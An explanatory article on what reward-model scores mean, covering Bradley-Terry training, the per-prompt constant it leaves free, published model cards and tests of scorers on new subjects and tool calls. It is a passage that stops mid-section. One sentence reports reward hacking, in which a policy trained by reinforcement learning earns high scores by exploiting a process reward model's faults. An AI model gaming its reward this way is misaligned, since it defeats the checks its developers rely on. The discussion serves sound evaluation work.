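# Documenting where a reward model's scores are valid

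## What a reward model's score means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, giving higher numbers to responses that people, or a set of rules, judged better. Developers of large language models use these scores where human judgment of every output would cost too much. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses receive higher scores. Researchers call the language model being scored the policy.

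Many developers now publish their reward models, and other people use them for tasks, languages and policies that the developers never tested. The model always returns a score, but whether that score means anything depends largely on how the developers trained the model.

### From preference pairs to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was then split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. The team then took a language model with six billion parameters, removed the final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and trained the rest to output a single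 number.

Training needs a rule that connects two numbers to one label. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

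The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. If the labeler did choose A, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. If the labeler chose B, it contributes 1.31. Training therefore widens the gap between two responses where the labels point one way and keeps it narrow where they conflict. They conflict often. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices with 72% accuracy.

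A reward model's score is therefore a prediction about labelers' choices. A large gap between the scores of two responses means that labelers like these, given responses like these, would probably have picked the higher-scoring one. The base model also affects scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from one developer, with the same preference data but different base models. For "the greatest thing ever", one gave its top score to "Love" and the other to "Freedom".

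### The constant that training leaves free

If we add 5 to both scores in the example, A has 7 and B has 6. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31.

The same holds for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Both responses in an ordinary preference pair answer the same prompt, so an offset c(x) added to both scores cancels in every term of the loss. The offset can differ between prompts, for example +5 for one and −3 for another, without changing the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this as a "well-known under-specification issue" with this family of preference models.

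Training a reward model only on preferences between answers to the same prompt does not make its scores comparable between prompts. For example, one model might score two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 0.5 and −0.5. A second model might give the tax answers the same scores but the poems 5.5 and 4.5. Their losses are identical because the scores in each pair differ by 1 in both models. Yet the first model ranks both tax answers above both poems, and the second does the reverse. The preference pairs give no basis for choosing between these rankings.

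Developers can fix the constant, though some ways of doing so add no information. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero, which fixes one constant for the whole model but not the separate constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. This sets c(x) only by convention, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones end up centered near the same point. Information about how good the answers are overall has to come from other labels, such as ratings of single responses. Pairs that span two prompts could also supply it, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory has never ruled them out.

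The level that the loss leaves free for each prompt matters less in practice than the algebra might suggest, but enough to worry about. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. With six open reward models, the kept responses had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They then removed each prompt's level by subtracting the average score of separate responses to that prompt. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the mean rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest drops came from models trained on pairs. The prompt levels evidently carried useful information, perhaps because one network has to score every prompt.

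Ordinary accuracy tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they cannot detect whether a reward model's scores are shifted by a different constant for each prompt. In a controlled comparison of small reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the version trained without a target for a prompt's average rating was best at ordering pairs within a prompt (76.1% correct, against 75.3% for the version with the right target). However, the set of responses it selected was rated 0.12 points lower. The relation between a response's score and its rank can also differ between prompts, as *InfAlign* (2024) found when it scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts.

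### Kinds of scorer

InstructGPT uses an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a finished answer. Developers can train such a model on preference pairs, but where answers are either right or wrong, as in mathematics, they often train it as a classifier that estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, and the meaning of those scores depends on how the steps in its training data were labeled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers label a step by whether it is correct in itself, and others by how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. A correct step can still be unlikely to lead to a correct answer, so a score of 0.9 means different things under the two schemes. In the mathematics experiments of *Let's Verify Step by Step*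 (2023), process reward models chose better solutions out of 500 candidates than outcome reward models trained on the same datasets. But a model's accuracy in judging final answers is no evidence that it can find faulty steps, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls for testing each ability separately.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies that the model gets no training for this task. The instructions in the prompt set the criterion, so a user who edits them in effect changes the measure. Generative reward models fall between LLM judges and other reward models. They write out a judgment before giving a verdict, as a judge does, but many of them are trained to evaluate.

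### Four uses

Reward model scores have four main uses: reinforcement learning, data filtering, selecting answers when a model is in service (usually by best-of-N), and evaluation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists the first three. As an example of evaluation, the InstructGPT team used reward model scores to choose among fine-tuned versions of its language model. The analyses in *Direct Preference Optimization* and by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the free constant matters for only some of these uses.

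| Use | What happens to the score | Effect of a constant added to all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | An algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | None on the best policy, though training may be less stable |
| Best-of-N | The system samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one | None |
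| Data filtering | A developer scores responses to many prompts and keeps those at the top or above a cutoff | Changes which responses stay in |
| Evaluation by average score | A tester compares the average scores of several policies | Cancels if all policies answer the same prompts; otherwise can change the ranking |
| Evaluation by pass mark | A tester accepts every response that scores above one fixed mark | Changes which responses pass, even if all policies answer the same prompts |

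The uses also differ in how strongly they select for the scorer's errors. A filter chooses among existing responses, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses that the scorer overrates. This may partly explain why process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models used in reinforcement learning can suffer severe reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the scorer's faults.

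### The domain of validity

A reward model's domain of validity is the combination of prompts, responses, judging criterion and use for which there is evidence that the scores mean what users take them to mean. Outside that domain the scores may still be good, but nobody has shown that they are. Using a reward model outside its domain is a scope mismatch, which can arise from any one of the four parts even when the other three match.

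*Prompts.* InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English. A team that used its reward model to rank answers to Swahili questions would have almost no relevant training data to support the ranking. Scores may also be less reliable when prompts differ from the training data in subject or difficulty. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models lose accuracy under these changes.

*Source of the responses.* Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, at several sizes, varying only the random seeds. On held-out data like their training data, the 25 models were nearly equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They agreed much less when the responses came from a different source. When one reward model picked the best of several samples from a policy, models with a different pretraining seed scored its picks markedly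 lower than it did. On the summarization and dialogue tasks, two such models picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on the summarization task lowered agreement further. A reward model can also score responses too high or too low simply because of which language model wrote them, and *CHARM* (2025) presents a correction for this.

The InstructGPT team told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Both choices were deliberate, and the paper discloses them. But someone who downloaded a reward model trained on such labels might read a high score as a sign of safety, even though the labelers had been told to put helpfulness above safety when the two conflicted.

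A cutoff is the clearest example of a use that requires scores to mean the same thing across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer prompts. On the other half it kept 26% to 35%, which is tolerable. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset from the same series, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that rise could reflect better responses in the newer dataset, and a different cutoff, fitted to limit the share of poor responses, transferred better for four of the six. Still, a developer who expected to keep the top 30% would have kept about half, even though the reward model's rankings within each prompt might have been sound.

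### Why published weights invite reuse

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. In 2025, the developer Skywork counted more than 750,000 downloads of its open reward models and their datasets over nine months, and Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models.

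Downloading an existing reward model is attractive because it is free and runs at once, whereas building one means paying for labels on thousands of prompts. The downloaded model will also score any text. If it was trained on English chat, it will still score a legal brief in Portuguese, and neither the score nor an error message will show that the brief is unlike its training data. Leaderboards add to the appeal by reducing each model to an average. The top model in the results of Malik and colleagues averaged 84.1 across six areas, but it scored 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers and only 66.3 for checking precise instructions such as a ban on the letter u. They also warn that the highest scorer can be a poor choice for RLHF if it comes from a different model lineage than the policy.

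A downloader who wants to know more has to turn to the documentation, which varies in quality. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviews earlier research that graded model cards, the short documents published alongside the weights, from 0 to 5. That research found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

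## What to record about training, and what published cards record

Developers know a good deal about a reward model's domain of validity before they test it, including where the prompts came from, who labeled the responses and how much text the model can take in. Recording these facts takes little effort and lets readers see which uses have no evidence behind them, though it does not show that the scores are right. The usual place to record them is the model card, a format that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed partly to discourage people from using models in contexts that do not suit them.

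### Facts to record before testing

Readers can use the sources of the prompts to work out which subjects and languages the training data leave out. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, for example, reports that all the human labels OpenAI used to train its summarization models in 2020 concerned posts from the online forum Reddit. Someone who wants to rank summaries of court rulings can therefore tell that no labeler judged anything similar. Prompt sources also affect how to read benchmark results. Skywork removed 4,957 preference pairs from the training data of an early reward model because their wording overlapped heavily with prompts in RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2. Outsiders can check for such overlap only if they know where the prompts came from. Without that check, they may mistake a high benchmark score for evidence of how the model performs on prompts it has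 never seen.

The card should also name the models that wrote the training responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that perform similarly on familiar responses agree much less on responses from another source. If the training responses all came from small, older models, a reader should test the scores before relying on them for a much stronger policy, because that policy's mistakes may look different.

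Labels can come from people, from a language model or from both. NVIDIA's card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* compares the model with a Skywork reward model trained partly on labels from GPT-4, using six sets of hard chat questions. On the three sets where people had chosen the right answers, the Skywork model led by at most 2.2 percentage points. On the three where GPT-4 had chosen them, it led by 10.8 to 19.2 points. NVIDIA suggests that the Skywork model had become better at predicting GPT-4's preferences but not people's. NVIDIA was explaining its own model's lower score, and the six sets may differ in other ways. Still, the results give some reason to be wary of using a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels as a stand-in for human opinion.

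Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They report that developers rarely disclose in any standard way when another model's outputs or preferences shaped their own model.

The labeling instructions define what "better" meant. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first, so a reader of their instructions would know not to use that reward model as a safety filter. The rating criteria matter for the same reason. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* returns five scores for each response: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity measures the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, so a user who added up all five scores as marks of quality would be rewarding length. Merged datasets may use different rating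 scales. The developer of *intern vl 2.5 reward*, a model that scores answers about images, warns that nobody aligned the scales of its data sources.

The base model passes on values, and it also shows whether two scorers can serve as independent checks on each other. *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* uses Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, itself a reward model, as its base, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. A team that trained a policy with one and evaluated it with the other would probably miss some of the errors they share. The base model's name also lacks the "v0.2" that marks Skywork's cleaned data, so the original data's overlap with RewardBench may have carried over.

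Input format and length limits belong on the card because a user who gets them wrong usually still receives a score. Skywork advises users of its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models to stay within 16,384 tokens (word pieces), the longest input in the training data. It also advises them to leave out system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. A team that scores its chatbot's logs unedited could easily include these prompts by mistake. Users of process reward models also need to know how to separate the steps. The sample code for *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*, a scorer for mathematical reasoning, reads one score at each separator, so a solution without separators would yield no step scores.

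The record should also include any processing of the model's scores. NVIDIA supplies a script for its 70-billion-parameter model that rounds every score to a whole number from 0 to 4, because one of its training methods needs whole numbers. For ranking or filtering, the company recommends the unrounded scores, which requires disabling two lines of code. Someone who missed that note would get ties between responses that the model had scored differently.

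### OpenAI's summarization card

OpenAI's *Summarization model trained with human feedback* (2020) has the strictest rules on scope of the cards compared here. OpenAI tested the model only on Reddit posts and on news articles from one dataset, and it tells users to evaluate the model in any other domain before using it there. It places non-English text out of scope because all the summaries used in fine-tuning were in English. It also advises against fully automated use where the stakes are high. The card is a little less strict about secondary uses, where OpenAI expects that people may also summarize search results or product reviews, with more variable results.

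But these rules are about the summarizer, which is the policy. The reward model appears only in the account of training, as a second network of the same size whose score the summarizer was trained to raise. According to the README of its GitHub repository, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, OpenAI also released code that runs the trained reward model, along with the policy and an earlier baseline. People could therefore use the reward model, but the card that accompanied it was written for the summarizer.

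Part of that card also applies to the reward model. Its data section describes the labels used to train the reward model, about 70,000 comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post, written by the summarization model, by baseline models or by people. Outside contractors did most of the labeling, following OpenAI's definition of a good summary, and the card refers readers to the research paper for the instructions. The card describes its preference data better than most of the later cards do. Its rule against use in untested domains also makes sense for the reward model, since the labels came from the same forum.

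The evidence that the summarizers perform well does not carry over so easily to the reward model. OpenAI found that its summarizers wrote excellent short summaries of news articles, although they had seen news only in pretraining and all the human feedback concerned Reddit posts. With length held equal, labelers rated the larger summarizer's output above the human-written reference summaries. But a policy can write good news summaries even if the reward model that trained it ranks other people's news summaries badly. The card's one length limit, 24 to 48 tokens per summary, likewise describes what the summarizer can write, so a reader can only guess how the reward model scores a 200-token summary.

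### Cards for reward models

NVIDIA's main card for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does describe the reward model itself. NVIDIA intends the model for use in English, both to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the judgments that people supply in RLHF. The card also gives the base model, the training data (HelpSteer2, with 10,000 pairs of English responses) and a limit of 4,096 tokens. From these details, a reader can tell that the model should be tested before it is used on Portuguese and that it can't score a 50-page contract in one piece.

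The "Limitations" section is much less useful. In it NVIDIA warns that the model may "return toxic responses" and generate inaccurate answers, but a model that outputs five numbers can do neither. The passage reads as if copied from the card of a text generator. Users of the scorer need to know that NVIDIA trained it on English preference data and has not tested it in other languages, but this limit is on a separate page, a subcard to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*. The subcard is also inconsistent, giving the number of output scores as nine in one row and five in another.

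NVIDIA has published two cards for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The longer one, on Hugging Face, warns that a higher score means a better response only when both responses answer the same prompt. The warning is needed because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a free constant for each prompt, and it should keep careful readers from setting one pass mark for all prompts. The shorter card, *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, accompanies NVIDIA's online service for the model. It omits both this warning and the restriction to English conversations, though it describes the model as ready for commercial use.

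A later card, for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2025), lists the use case as labeling a response to a user's query with a reward score. Every reward model does that, so the entry doesn't exclude any uses.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained a reward model, *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM*, alongside its OLMo 2 language models, and most of the reward model's card describes the language models. Ai2 first describes this seven-billion-parameter reward model as a variant of the 13-billion-parameter model, produced with direct preference optimization, a method for training policies. Later in the card, Ai2 more plausibly gives its origin as the seven-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. The results table covers 17 language models on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, but includes no measure of how well the reward model ranks responses. The card also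 does not identify the preference data. The sample code at the top of the page loads the reward model as a text generator and prompts it for the capital of France.

Ai2 documented a later release better. *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists two preference datasets, the language and the base model in its header, where software can also read them.

Skywork-Reward-V2 matters more in practice, since Hugging Face counted 50,979 downloads of its main version in a single month. Its card covers operation well, with the base model of each of the eight versions, the input rules and results on seven benchmarks. It describes the training data as 26 million preference pairs that people and language models curated together, but omits where the prompts came from, which models wrote the responses and what the labelers were told. It also has no section on limits. Skywork recommends the main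 version for "most use cases". Yet *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, a paper on the same work, attributes the weakness of earlier open reward models mainly to preference data that are often narrow in scope, labeled by machines or poorly checked. A reader cannot tell from the card how broad the new data are or how much of the labeling machines did, and the only indication of how well the data were checked is the word "carefully".

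On its card, Skywork discloses that it reversed the labels on about a third of the 40 million pairs used to train an experimental version, and it recommends that version only for research or other non-production purposes. This disclosure is worth copying because the experimental version beat the main one on all seven benchmarks, averaging 88.6 against 85.8, so anyone choosing by benchmark average alone would have picked it.

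The table compares the information each card contains about the reward model and excludes the papers and datasets the card links to. The column for the larger NVIDIA model includes its subcard, and the column for the smaller one covers the longer of its two cards.

| Fact | OpenAI, summarizer | NVIDIA, 340B | NVIDIA, 70B | Ai2, OLMo 2 | Skywork, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sources | Reddit posts | Dataset name only | Dataset name only | No | No |
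| Writers of the responses | The policy, baseline models and people | No | "Human, Synthetic" | No | No |
| Labelers | Mostly outside contractors | No | People | No | People and language models |
| Labeling instructions | Reference to the paper | Five criteria with definitions | General aims | No | No |
| Base model | Size only | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a contradiction | Yes |
| Input format | For the summarizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
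| Length limit | For the summarizer | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens | No | 16,384 tokens |
| Intended use | For the summarizer | English data generation and training | Rating English conversations | Research and education | "Most use cases" |
| Limits of the scores | No | Untested outside English | Not comparable between prompts | No | No |
| Tests of the scorer | No | RewardBench | RewardBench | No | Seven benchmarks |

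The four reward model cards are most informative about how to run the model and least informative about who wrote and judged the training responses. A link to the training data can fill part of this gap. Readers of NVIDIA's cards, for example, can look at the prompts in HelpSteer2, which is an open dataset. Readers of the OLMo 2 card would first have to find out which preference data Ai2 used.

### Missing cards and candid ones

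Some repositories have no documentation. A Hugging Face user, goldmermaid, published *rlhf_reward_model* without a card, and the site's tags list only the software and the type of network. ritzzai's *OPRM-7B* has an empty card file. CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_rm_checkpoint* also has no card, but it appears from its name to be a reward model for OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Hugging Face lists one app that uses it, named "chatlawv1". If that app scores legal answers, as its name suggests, this use doesn't match the model's apparent scope, and nothing in the repository would have warned the app's builder.

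Software can also produce a card that looks complete. *Model Card for out_biprm_math_qwen2.5_rlhflow_mistral_7b* follows a template from TRL, a library for training language models. The model is a process reward model for mathematics, but the card's example asks it to write an answer to a question about time travel.

A few obscure models have more candid cards than the popular ones. The developer of the image scorer intern vl 2.5 reward, which had four downloads in a month, warns that nobody has checked the training data for overlap with the test set and that readers should interpret the reported 69.52% with that in mind. In *Qwen2.5-1.5B-SHARP-Step*, ZaandaTeika states that the model is for finding unsupported or wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and for choosing among several solutions.

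*npc fin prm 7b* (Bachu, 2026) documents a process reward model for financial reasoning. The model's scores put examples in nearly the same order as the reference labels, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on 200 examples. But the scores are poor as probabilities, with an average gap of about 0.21 between the predicted chance and the observed frequency. They may therefore be good enough for ranking financial reasoning, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Bachu also reports that three of the four qualities the model rates rise and fall together, so high scores on all three provide little more information than a high score on one.

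### How often cards state uses and limits

These few cards were not chosen at random, so they may not be typical of reward model cards. Larger studies cover all kinds of AI models on Hugging Face, so they can only suggest what to expect from cards for reward models.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards as they stood in October 2022, using keywords to detect each section. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. About a third of the training sections described the data. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% stated what the model was for and 8.1% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week.

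Newer figures are similar. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool turns a model's public documentation into a machine-readable inventory. It found training datasets for 39% of the models and technical limitations for 17%. The figure for limitations was 49% among repositories that both linked a paper and declared a dataset, and 7% among those that did neither.

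Their result for intended use was 0%. This is hard to believe, because the NVIDIA card above has a section headed "Intended use", and evaluation metrics and several other fields also came out at exactly zero. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may influence which fields appear, which is a more likely explanation for the zeros than cards never including these fields.

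Smaller samples give much higher rates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. It also found that cards often mention limitations but rarely describe them in depth. In *Learning From the Best*, a keyword search found intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of a much larger sample, 159,000 models, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets. These percentages depend heavily on which models a study includes and what it counts as an entry, so no single one is a reliable rate.

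Among the most popular models, downloads are a poor guide to which cards are good. Liang and colleagues found limitations sections on 39% of the 100 most-downloaded models' cards, more than double the overall rate. But among the top 500 in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and the number of safety and governance terms on a card. All but two of the 500 had a card, and how much it covered depended mostly on the developer. These findings can both be true because the first compares the most popular models with the rest of the site, while the second compares popular models with one another. The second finding is the relevant one for someone choosing between two well-known reward models.

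Lack of time is a weak reason for not publishing a card. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and Liang and colleagues report that each took about 40 minutes. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but the other 26 showed no clear effect. The employee had not trained these models and presumably relied on public information, whereas a reward model's developer could start with the labeling instructions they already have.

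## Testing a reward model on new subjects and tasks

The cards compared above report either scores on general benchmarks or no tests of the scorer. Someone who wants to use a mathematics scorer on legal questions, or a chat scorer on an AI agent's database queries, will usually have to test it on that task first. A few hundred outputs with known verdicts can show that a scorer performs about as well as guessing, but they are too few to measure a small gain.

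### A procedure in four steps

A tester starts with the tasks the scores will be used for and divides them finely enough to see where the reward model fails. For example, recalling a legal rule and applying it to a set of facts may deserve separate tests. Including one task close to the model's training data helps explain failures. If the model does well on that task but badly on the others, the new subject is probably the problem. If it does badly on all of them, the tester may have used the wrong input format.

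Next, the tester collects outputs, some known to be right and some known to be wrong. Answer keys, program tests and reference tool calls make it easy to label outputs, but open-ended work such as translation or summarizing needs human ratings. The wrong outputs should contain mistakes that a policy really makes, because almost any scorer can reject gibberish. The best source of outputs is the policy that the reward model will score in use, since reward models agree much less on responses from unfamiliar sources.

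An accuracy figure means little without a baseline that needs no reward model. If a system reaches 62% by sampling 16 answers and keeping the most common one, a reward model that raises that to 63% adds one point. When the test is to pick the better of two outputs, the baseline is the 50% expected from random guessing.

Finally, the tester reports each task separately, with the number of examples and the method used to turn scores into choices. These tests measure selection among fixed outputs, and a reward model that passes them can still fail in reinforcement learning.

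### Majority voting, weighted voting and the lowest step score

Majority voting samples several solutions to one question and takes the most common answer. It needs no reward model and works wherever a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

Weighted majority voting adds up scores instead of counting solutions. If solution i reaches answer aᵢ and has score wᵢ, the total for an answer a is

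W(a) = sum of wᵢ over all solutions with aᵢ = a,

and the answer with the largest total wins. Setting every wᵢ to 1 turns this back into majority voting.

With a process reward model, the tester first has to reduce the step scores to one number. A common choice is the lowest:

wᵢ = min(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢₖ),

where sᵢⱼ is the score of step j in solution i. A solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85 gets 0.20. The reasoning is that one bad step can ruin an argument, and the average, 0.725, would largely hide it.

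Suppose three solutions reach answer B, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and two reach answer C, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Majority voting picks B by three to two. Weighted voting picks C by 1.2 to 1.1. Best-of-N also picks C, because C has the highest single score. If the lower-scoring solution for C had scored 0.1, weighted voting would pick B, while best-of-N would still pick C.

In weighted voting, a model that gives every solution the same score reproduces the majority vote exactly, and with 16 solutions even random scores will usually come close to it. A result equal to the majority-vote baseline may therefore come from a scorer with no useful information. Best-of-N is more sensitive to a poor scorer, because with random scores it picks a random solution, which is usually less likely to be right than the majority answer.

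### Mathematics scorers on other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-trained process reward models on the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions. The test set had 150 questions per category, minus 41 duplicates, for a total of 2,059. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each question. The main comparison uses 16 of them and picks the answer by a vote in which each solution is weighted by its lowest step score.

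One of the scorers was Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, trained on PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step. Zeng and colleagues also built VersaPRM, a process reward model trained on data from all 14 categories. The table gives results for eight of them, with gains in percentage points over majority voting. The fifth column converts Qwen's gain into a number of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Majority voting | Gain, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | The same gain in questions | Gain, VersaPRM |
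|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 62.40% | 4.80 | 7.2 | 6.47 |
| Physics | 150 | 58.53% | 2.94 | 4.4 | 6.34 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 58.67% | 2.00 | 3.0 | 7.46 |
| Business | 149 | 61.34% | 1.68 | 2.5 | 3.16 |
| Law | 145 | 35.93% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 7.93 |
| Philosophy | 149 | 44.83% | 0.34 | 0.5 | 4.30 |
| Computer science | 150 | 55.80% | 0.33 | 0.5 | 2.80 |
| History | 150 | 49.20% | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.47 |

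The Qwen model helped most in mathematics, less in physics and chemistry, and hardly at all in law or history. Its average gain over all 14 categories was 1.02 points, which understates the gain in mathematics and overstates it in law. Subject names are only a rough guide to where a scorer will work. Zeng and colleagues class computer science as close to mathematics, yet the Qwen model helped less there than in business.

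The paper's abstract gives the Qwen model's gain in law as 1.3 points, but the detailed results list that gain for another scorer, Math-Shepherd, and a gain of 0.35 points for the Qwen model. Anyone copying such numbers into a validity statement should take them from the full table.

The choice of method made a large difference. With best-of-N, the open mathematics scorers did not beat majority voting even in the subjects close to mathematics. The Qwen model's gain in physics is therefore evidence for using it to weight votes on physics questions, but not for letting it pick a solution alone.

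### What 150 questions can show

A gain of half a question is too small to mean much, and even the larger gains are uncertain. (Fractions of a question presumably arise because the results are averages over several draws of 16 solutions.)

Let b be the share of questions that weighted voting gets right and majority voting gets wrong, and c the share for which the reverse is true. The gain is b − c. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing only n questions, is approximately

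√([b + c − (b − c)²] / n).

Suppose the two methods differ on 10% of the questions (b + c = 0.10). In mathematics, the standard error is then about 2.6 points, and a 95% interval for the gain of 4.80 runs from roughly −0.2 to 9.8. For law, the interval runs from −4.8 to 5.5. On this assumption, the law results can't rule out a gain as large as the one measured in mathematics.

The evidence against transfer is stronger when the nine categories outside mathematics and closely related subjects are combined, for a total of 1,309 questions. The Qwen model gained 0.40 points on these questions, with an interval from about −1.3 to 2.1 under the same assumption. Four other mathematics scorers gained between 0.10 and 0.86 points on them, compared with 1.67 to 3.00 in mathematics. So these models probably add little in weighted voting outside mathematics and the sciences, but the results for any single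 subject are much less certain. Measuring a two-point gain in law with a standard error of one point would require about 1,000 questions.

VersaPRM's gains are larger, but they were measured on questions similar to its training questions. Both sets came from MMLU-Pro. Zeng and colleagues kept them separate, so the model had not seen the answers to the test questions, but it had seen up to 500 other questions from each category, in the same format and with solutions by the same Llama model. The 7.93-point gain in law is good evidence for using VersaPRM on more MMLU-Pro law questions, but a legal aid service that wanted to check advice to tenants would need to test it on that task.

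A further experiment shows that VersaPRM had learned more than the format. Zeng and colleagues trained one version only on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all categories. Both training sets had the same number of examples in the MMLU-Pro format, but the mixed version did better in both mathematics and other subjects. The variety of subjects must therefore have contributed.

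The training labels are another reason for caution. A larger Llama model, given the correct answer, marked the first wrong step in each solution. When Zeng and colleagues checked the labels for 30 questions by hand, they agreed with the label on 83% of the solutions marked fully correct and 70% of those marked as containing an error. They estimate that about three quarters of the solutions have the right label. The reward model evidently learned something useful from these labels, but testing it on final answers does little to show whether it correctly identifies the faulty step.

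### Tool calls

A reward model that accurately scores familiar kinds of output on a subject may still fail to do so for an unfamiliar kind. Many AI systems now make tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. Each call names a function and fills in its parameters, such as the city and date for a weather lookup. One wrong digit can make a call useless even if it is almost identical to the correct one.

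*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) introduces FC-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones. The researchers took user requests, lists of available tools and correct calls from an existing benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They had 25 language models answer the requests and kept only the wrong calls. The test has 1,500 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect call for the same request. A reward model passes an item if it gives the correct call the higher score.

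In 650 pairs, the incorrect call has a wrong parameter value, such as five players for a game when the user asked for six. The incorrect call has the wrong function name in another 403 pairs and the wrong number of functions in 245. In the remaining 202, it has missing or unexpected parameters, values of the wrong type, or a faulty output format.

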